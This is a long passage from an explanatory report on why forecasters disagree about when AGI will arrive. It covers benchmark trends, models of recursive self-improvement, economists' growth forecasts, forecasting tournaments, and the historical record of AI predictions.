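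A year of benchmark results can't settle the disagreement about near-term AGI. In a 2025 survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast the year's best scores on five benchmarks. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

The same dispute can arise over METR's time horizons. Suppose two forecasters agree that the horizon doubles every four months, which was Kokotajlo's estimate in 2026 according to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. One thinks AI could take over an AI company's coding once it reliably completed tasks that take a person a year. The other thinks it would have to complete three-year tasks. Tripling the horizon takes about 1.6 doublings, so their dates differ by only about six months.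 Even a hundredfold difference would separate them by about 27 months. Someone who accepts the trend but puts AGI in the 2040s must therefore believe that the trend will slow, or that completing such tasks isn't enough, however long they are.

There are good reasons for the second belief. METR's original study of time horizons covered only software tasks, which suit AI unusually well. RE-Bench, another METR test, consists of seven machine-learning problems with clear goals and quick feedback, while a real research project can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Office work also depends on context that is hard to supply to an AI system, which may write excellent emails but can't follow up on a conversation it has no information about.

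Revenue is better evidence of usefulness, because customers have to pay. The AI Digest forecasters, who were unusually optimistic about AI, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The companies reached $30.4 billion. But Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, cites reports that some employers who cut staff are now hiring again, partly because of AI's costs and limitations. Both can be true if firms buy AI to help their employees and find that it can't replace them.

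Lifland and Erdil would learn more from trials in which AI systems did whole jobs, including the interruptions and missing information, than from another set of test scores. If the systems with the best scores also did those jobs well, Erdil would have reason to predict an earlier date.

### Will AI research feed on itself?

AI might overcome its remaining weaknesses quickly if it could do the necessary research itself. Anthropic says that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code its engineers merge. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying snippets from chatbots to using agents that write entire files, and warns that AI able to build its own successors might be harder to control. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart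 described by Willison (2026). But the companies' research may have sped up much less than their use of AI has grown.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. They call the efficiency of AI algorithms *A*. If a developer can reach the same ability with a third of the computing power, *A* has tripled. The rate at which researchers improve *A* is *Ȧ*, and the capability of AI systems is *C*. Progress accelerates by itself if

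$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

Each *ε* is an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity named by its first subscript when the quantity named by its second changes by 1%. The first term measures how much past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The product measures the feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds further improvements faster. If the first term were 0.4, the product would have to be more than 0.6 for the total to exceed 1. If the total is below 1, the growth rate falls over time unless companies add people or chips.

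Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the world is to this threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. They calculate that the threshold is met if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents appeared, though the gain seems to be rising. Over ten points, gains of 9% a point would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times at 15%.

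The futurist Ramez Naam also thinks the loop is too weak, but by a much wider margin. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas going from 9% to 15% takes an increase of about two thirds. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

The available data can't show which margin is right. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency that include threefold and tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold, with everything else held fixed, would roughly double the estimated return to research, a bigger change than the one from 9% to 15%. In a research note (METR, 2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

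Even if Naam is right, AGI could still come soon, because the condition assumes that companies stop adding chips and staff, and they haven't. Naam himself expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has.

The main reason to expect a weak loop is that discoveries get harder. The Korea Times cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI companies might respond by running millions of AI researchers. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that many agents working in parallel get through a list of problems faster but help much less when the problem is harder.

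Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think that agents can contribute to research on their own but so far collect only the low-hanging fruit. A METR experiment reported by The Decoder fits this view. It used a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors had already achieved a 33-fold speedup, and METR estimated that each further 1% took people about 16 hours. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 of computing power, started from a highly optimised version and made only small contributions.

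Bottlenecks could also cut an acceleration short. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need no computing power, the total would fall by only half. Experiments could also be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. If AI researchers need that many experiments, adding more researchers would mostly lengthen the queue for chips.

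AI could also speed up its own development without becoming generally capable. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) questions the common assumption that superintelligence in every field would follow soon after AI automates AI research. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The two kinds of skill might be hard to separate in practice, because coding and mathematics are useful well beyond AI companies.

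Newer evidence suggests that the loop is stronger than sceptics thought, at least inside Anthropic. METR evaluators examined the company's progress and concluded that the acceleration in late 2025 didn't come from faster growth in training compute. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, cautions that their report relies on unpublished data and on Anthropic's own capability index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos was on trend by outside estimates of its score on Epoch's index, but represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. His best guess is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and multi-step tasks, which would fit an acceleration in the narrow skills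 alone.

METR's report changed some minds. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that AGI was further off because AI lacked continual learning. He now argues that AI research resembles the mathematics that AI suddenly became so good at, because in both a tireless worker can make many small gains.

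AI companies could do the most to resolve this point of disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Outsiders could then check regularly whether the total was approaching 1.

### How fast does capability change the economy?

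In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades and remained under human control. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing products and getting people to adopt them each have their own speed limits. Before a model that passes a medical exam can change a hospital, someone has to turn it into a tool, test it on patients, fit it into the staff's routines and decide who is liable for its errors. They expect that, as AI takes over more tasks, more jobs will consist of directing and checking it.

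The Korea Times makes a related point about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The Los Alamos laboratory, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the cost, and the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. If progress in medicine or energy depends mostly on factories and trials, a data centre full of genius-level AIs would speed it up less than proponents expect.

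*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply published by the AI Futures Project in July 2025, argues that people don't wait for institutions to adapt, since doctors and lawyers were already using chatbots at work. A sufficiently capable system might also remove limits that slowed earlier inventions such as electricity, because it could help design and make the hardware it runs on. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives an example. If a chip that costs $2 an hour to run could do a knowledge worker's job, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Investors would then put trillions of dollars into making chips, and AI would help speed up production.

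People from both camps later wrote a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI deployed in the near future wouldn't be normal. Some of the dispute about adoption is therefore about when strong AGI will exist.

So far the economy has changed less than AI has. According to Noahpinion, AGI is already here, but the world is much the same apart from a huge boom in data centres. Revenue is evidence of greater change, since the leading AI companies' combined total grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The share of working hours in which people use generative AI is easier to interpret. It was about 3% in the United States in 2024, and economists expect it to be 10% in 2030, or 24% if AI progresses rapidly. A much higher figure would count against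 Narayanan and Kapoor's view, especially if productivity also rose.

### What economists disagree about

These expectations come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours. Only 121 of the 4,866 experts invited were in the final sample, so it may not represent the professions well. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and Karger and colleagues adjusted their results for experience and region.

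Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, in scenarios much like LEAP's. The average economist gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. But the median economist forecast annual growth of only 2.5% in US gross domestic product (GDP), both for the late 2020s and for the late 2040s. Under rapid progress, the median economist forecast 3.3% and 3.5% for those periods, and AI experts forecast 5.3% for the late 2040s. No group's median came near the 30% growth that some writers on AI have discussed.

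Karger and colleagues then asked whether economists' forecasts differ because they disagree about AI or about the economy. The method works like three random draws: first a scenario, according to the forecasters' probabilities, then a forecaster, and then an outcome from the range that forecaster considers possible. This lets the researchers divide the total variance of the outcomes into four parts.

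| Economists' forecast | Each person's uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement about effects within a scenario | Each person's uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |

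Most of the variance in economists' forecasts comes from their uncertainty about their own predictions. Where they disagree with each other, it is almost entirely about how AI would affect the economy. For growth in 2030, disagreement accounts for 16.4% of the variance, with 16.1 percentage points from AI's economic effects and 0.3 from the pace of AI. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagreed mainly about the pace of AI and much less about the economics.

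The economists disagreed about the pace of AI, but the pace matters little in these results because most of them expect even rapid progress to have modest effects. A quarter of them put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. If rapid progress adds only one percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7% to 20% raises the overall growth forecast by 0.13 points. The same change raises the forecast by 3.7 points for someone who thinks rapid progress would lift growth from 2.5% to 30%.

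The other columns may also include some disagreement about AI. The calculation compares rapid progress with slow and moderate progress combined, so it counts a dispute over whether progress will be slow or moderate as one about effects. This probably matters little for growth in 2030, since the median forecasts for those two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart. People may also have imagined different systems when they read "rapid", although Karger and colleagues found participants' written explanations broadly consistent. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards the past.

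### Why months of argument changed so little

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent several months forecasting threats to humanity and debating their forecasts. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others. They disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The gap barely narrowed during the tournament, even though participants made thousands of forecasts and wrote millions of words.

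The organisers called this a puzzle. One explanation is that nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so rewards for the longest-range questions depended on predicting other participants' answers. Another is that each side had a reason to discount the other's views. Superforecasters might have suspected that people choose to study AI risk because they already fear it, and experts that superforecasters knew too little about AI.

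A follow-up project in 2023 brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. They ended almost as far apart as they began. None of the questions that could be resolved by 2030 explained more than a small part of their disagreement. But the sceptics saw a substantial risk of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, so the two groups differed partly over how fast the world can change.

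These projects were about catastrophe, and people who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about whether it will kill anyone. The two groups' estimates of that date have since moved much closer together, probably more because of ChatGPT and its successors than because of anyone's arguments.

### Incentives and selection

Early dates attract money and attention. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that venture capital rewards visions of enormous growth, and that a promise about the distant future stays useful because no one can check it yet. A vague goal such as AGI also appeals to many kinds of investor and can survive a disappointment, since a company can redefine it. The paper is theoretical and openly critical of the industry. It explains why companies would promise AGI whether or not it was close. This is a reason to give their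 promises less weight, but it doesn't make a late date more likely.

Selection can produce the same bias in people with nothing to sell. Many people who follow AI closely do so because they already expect a lot from it, though they may also know more about it. AI Digest recruited its forecasters mainly on the social network X and through its newsletter, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. AI Impacts used the same definition in its 2023 survey of a much broader group of researchers, and the median date was 2047.

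Incentives and training can also push experts toward late dates. AI has been through several cycles of hype and disappointment, so a professor who predicts AGI within five years risks looking foolish if it doesn't arrive, while one who predicts it in forty years will probably have retired before the prediction can be checked. Economists are trained to start from historical growth rates, all of which predate AGI. Well-known critics may lose readers if they concede a point, because those readers come to them for criticism.

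Both sides have motives to err, so outside checks deserve more weight than either side's assurances. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that people who brought their forecasts forward after METR's report should have believed Anthropic and OpenAI months earlier. But when only the companies could see the evidence, outsiders had good reason to wait for someone without shares in them. Even METR had to rely on Anthropic's index and on data that outsiders cannot yet check.

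## How confident predictions about AI have turned out

Experts have been confidently wrong about AI in both directions. People who volunteered a date for human-level machines, or for machines taking over a profession, have usually named one too early. Forecasters asked to predict how AI systems would score on tests have more often guessed too low. A planner may hear only half of this record, because sceptics tend to cite the missed dates and enthusiasts the underestimated scores.

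### The pioneers' dates

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, according to *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an online list of failed forecasts. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing "any work a man can do". He expressed no doubt about either date, and both were wrong.

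Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects expired predictions, counts a generation as thirty years and lists the forecast as failed in 1997. Minsky is better known for a 1970 magazine article that quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* notes that he later disputed the quotation's accuracy and context, which makes it weaker evidence than its fame suggests.

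Other early forecasters were less sure of themselves than these lists imply. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be built in the twentieth century. If he meant 60%, one failed prediction is weak evidence against his judgment. *Timeline of AI timelines* reports that Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that computers would answer questions indistinguishably from humans by 2000. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) describes the same forecast as a 30% pass rate on Turing's test, and Keenable adds that Turing made it conditional on how much memory computers would have.

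Most computer scientists of the period may not have shared the famous optimism. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, and his results suggest that most of them correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. His survey covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980, but their views are rarely quoted. Hindsight also distorts the record. *AI prediction case study 1*, an essay on the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field, warns that people easily convince themselves that past events were inevitable and that everyone at the time should have known.

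### Always 15 to 25 years away

Armstrong and Sotala analyzed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI, and they reduced each timeline to a single median date. People most often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

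Armstrong and Sotala (2012) mistakenly reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public data had no column recording who was an expert. They had apparently used a column recording how people reached their predictions. In that column, "expert authority" meant roughly that the person relied on expert intuition and gave no further argument. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups because they had argued for a date on one occasion and asserted one without argument on another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still cited the original finding as evidence that AI forecasters have a poor record.

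Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' occupation. AGI researchers put AGI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group were for more than 75 years ahead. The data are sparse, and the differences between groups don't show which group was more accurate. AI Impacts suggests that one reason for the differences is that optimistic people are more likely to become AI experts.

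A date that always stays about twenty years away looks foolish, but it isn't proof of bad reasoning. Suppose that someone in 1952 thought AGI had a 4% chance of arriving in any given year. Their median date would have been 17 years away, and if AGI had not come by 1962, their median would still have been 17 years away. What counts against them is the length of the wait. At 4% a year, the chance of going 60 years without AGI is

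$$0.96^{60} \approx 0.09,$$

so by 2012 their estimate would have looked too high for most of that period, though not absurdly so.

Surveys avoid the bias of hearing only from experts who choose to speak, but it is too early to check their forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a study based on a survey of machine-learning researchers, counted 19 surveys on human-level AI since 1972 and reported that every aggregate forecast was for a date after 2030.

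### Radiologists, robotaxis and programmers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. According to Keenable, a 2025 assessment found that radiologists were still in short supply and used AI as an aid. Hinton based his advice about a whole job on a forecast about reading scans. If medical schools had followed his advice, the shortage would have been worse.

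Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. It had none that year. *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual collection of dated forecasts with verdicts, quotes his 2024 prediction that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025, and rates it mostly false. In 2025 he said that superintelligence, by which he meant AI smarter than any human at anything, would come that year or "next year for sure". He announced in November 2026 that it had arrived, which was within his deadline. But his definition of superintelligence includes driving, so LeCun's objection about self-driving cars applies to the announcement.

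Dario Amodei's January 2025 forecast is still open, because the two to three years he allowed end between January 2027 and January 2028. His company, Anthropic, said in 2025 that it expected AI by late 2026 or early 2027 that would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any digital interface a human worker can, and work on its own for days or weeks. As of December 2026, OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is evidence of such ability in mathematics, but nobody has shown it across most disciplines. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a widely read 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and it also leaves his forecast of AGI by 2027 open. It notes that AI was strong at coding but had not yet carried out research from start to finish on its own.

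In 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* judges this false "in the relevant sense", because line counts are a poor measure of who did the work. In 2026 Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its engineers merge. The forecast was too early for the industry, but for Amodei's own company it was perhaps only a year or so early. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in 2025. None did, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result the next year. A planner who had dismissed either forecast as hype would have had little time to correct the mistake.

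Most of the forecasts for 2025 in that collection overestimated AI, and several were far more extreme than the rest. One person was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI, as he defined it, by the end of 2025. Another saw "zero chance" that 2026 would end without AI that could do all jobs. According to the collection, there is a selection effect, because people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive. The collection also includes sceptics who did well, such as Gary Marcus, who correctly predicted that no single system would complete more than four tasks from a list of hard ones by the end of 2025.

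### *AI 2027* at two thirds or three quarters of its speed

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario with many figures that anyone could check, in April 2025. In a 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms a leading company's best engineers, was 2030.

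In February 2026 they compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimate that the measures they could quantify had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At 50%, a change that they expected to take six months would have taken a year. The average hides large differences:

- **Coding tests.** They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
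- **Revenue.** They expected OpenAI's annualised revenue to reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion.
- **Company value.** They had OpenAI worth $500 billion in June 2025. It reached that value in October.
- **Competition.** They expected the leading developer to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. They later put the lead at two months or less.

The AI Futures Project's own mistakes affected some of the grades. METR's 80% time horizon rose at 1.04 times the pace of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. The two figures differ because the project had drawn the curve wrongly. It also scored poorly on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software research, mostly because it had overestimated the starting level. The project explains that METR's experiment, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools,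 came out after the scenario.

By August 2026 their estimate of the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo uses 75%. This doesn't by itself show that progress sped up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says they had removed old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where SWE-bench had been one of their clearest misses. The estimate also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February, averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% or 84% instead of about 65%. In August they said their largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not grown on the survey they had chosen to measure it. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects into one by mid-2026, which had not happened. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that revenue had pulled further ahead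 of the scenario since the first grading.

Kokotajlo had a good record before this. In 2021 he wrote a forecast of the years to 2026, which Scott Alexander, his co-author on AI 2027, calls almost entirely right in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander is not a neutral judge, but he also lists errors. Although Kokotajlo is known for predicting early dates, he was too late on two events. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI-generated propaganda that never arrived.

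### Tests that AI passed sooner than forecasters expected

The best evidence of overly cautious predictions comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts made their final forecasts that October. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

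| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result came in July 2025. The superforecasters' prediction received a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' received 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. Both groups were badly wrong, but the experts had thought a gold medal almost four times as likely as the superforecasters had.

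The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes a year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. They removed 0.01 million. The experts were further off on both because they expected more progress than the superforecasters did. They had also expected more progress on AI, where that made them more accurate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about the technologies they study, and not only greater knowledge.

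The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute does not conclude that either is the better guide. Members of the public were much less accurate, performing at about the level of the tournament's third percentile.

Its newer panel, LEAP, has also underestimated AI test scores. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%. That score matched the median forecast for 2030 less than two months after most panelists had made their predictions.

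A commenter on that post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those AI models had already solved. Luck could have played a part, but probably not a large one. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of the 15 about one time in twenty.

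In April and May 2026 the panel also forecast the longest METR time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. From a starting point of 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted a rise to 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast and less than 20 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. Some panelists may have seen METR's result before answering, which would make the medians look like better forecasts than they were.

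### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Some forecasts have been more accurate. The 421 people who took AI Digest's survey closely predicted how AI systems would score on several tests at the end of 2025. Epoch AI lists the median predictions and the actual scores.

| What they forecast | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
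| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating to medium | Low | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to high | Medium | 30% | Yes |
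| OpenAI raises its model-autonomy rating to medium | Low | 65% | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two details make the benchmark forecasts less impressive. The second figures for SWE-bench and FrontierMath come from o3, an OpenAI model whose results the organisers added several weeks after the survey opened. Some participants therefore saw the newer score before answering, and a rise from 24% to 40% is much easier to foresee than one from 2% to 40%. Epoch AI also called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close" when the best known score was 66.3%, but later corrected that score to 72.6%. With the correction, the median forecast was more than 12 points too low on two of the five tests and 7 points too high on one.

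Some participants underestimated Cybench scores because they didn't extrapolate from earlier scores and reasoned only that the test was hard. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. Many also doubted that a model could give real help to a non-expert trying to make a biological or chemical weapon, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met that standard. On the three risk ratings that OpenAI kept, the median forecasts did slightly worse than answering 50% every time would have. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.

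The largest error in dollars was underestimating revenue. The outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion explains only part of this error. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many participants assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. The median forecast for public concern was more than three times too high.

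Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become impressive at the rate people with short timelines expect, but useful only at the slower rate people with long timelines expect. The revenue figures are evidence against his claim about usefulness.

### Would a simple trend line have done better?

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited both rules. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

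The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* used a trend line to project that language models would match expert human forecasters in around a year on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically level with superforecasters in July 2026. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) studied several famous cases and found that experts were generally overconfident and that predictive models did better than expert judgement.

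But a model's forecast depends on its inputs. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra built an influential model, Bio Anchors, to estimate when developers would be able to afford to train human-level AI. According to Alexander's later review, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient, while 200% makes them 243 times as efficient. Her 30% figure came mainly from one study of an old image-recognition task where researchers had already found most of the easy gains. She had said she was least sure of this input, and her smaller errors also happened to make her forecast later.

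Lifland's experience with *AI 2027* also supports adding some human judgement to a model's forecast. His team's model forecast the superhuman coder for December 2028. He moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unidentified mistakes in the model, and in August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate.

Extrapolations also become less reliable the further they extend. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling and inferred a general law of acceleration. He applied the law to human thought and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Forecasters who extend a trend in AI test scores by one year have much better grounds than Adams did, but those who extend it to AGI have to assume, as he did, that the trend measures what they care about.

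### What carries over to AGI

Every AGI forecast that has clearly failed so far predicted AGI too early. This was almost inevitable, because a forecast of AGI by 1985 fails when 1985 ends, while a forecast of no AGI before 2050 can fail only if AGI arrives before then. Counting failed forecasts will therefore make the optimists look worse until one of them is right. Evidence of excessive caution has to come from smaller events, such as the Olympiad medal, which may be a poor guide to AGI.

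The smaller events also provide less evidence than their number suggests. In the tournament, experts gave each of the four AI results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, which drew wide attention only after the tournament closed. If that improvement made all four nearly certain, they count as little more than one surprise and favour the experts by perhaps 2 to 1 or 4 to 1. Simon's and Minsky's predictions were not fully independent either, because the two men knew each other's work and shared the hopes of a small field.

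Lists of bad predictions can't show how often experts are wrong, because they leave out the good ones. AI Impacts thinks optimistic forecasts are also more likely to be published. It concludes that predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative. A complete record is more useful, such as the one in the State of AI Report, an annual review that ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them all a year later. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. But its writers grade themselves, and their 48% success rate is hard to judge without knowing how confident they were, since it would be poor for forecasts made at 90% confidence and excellent for long shots. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) includes probabilities. In each of five categories, it gives an easier task about an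 80% chance and a harder one about a 20% chance, so readers can see whether the forecaster expected too much or too little.

Planners can't yet use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term views to trust. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with the probabilities they gave for various catastrophes by 2100. The organisers didn't test views about the date of AGI, so accuracy could still be linked to those, but the AI Digest survey found no clear link over a single year.

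The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by less than 1.1 to one and leave the disagreement almost unchanged.

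## Forming one probability from experts who disagree

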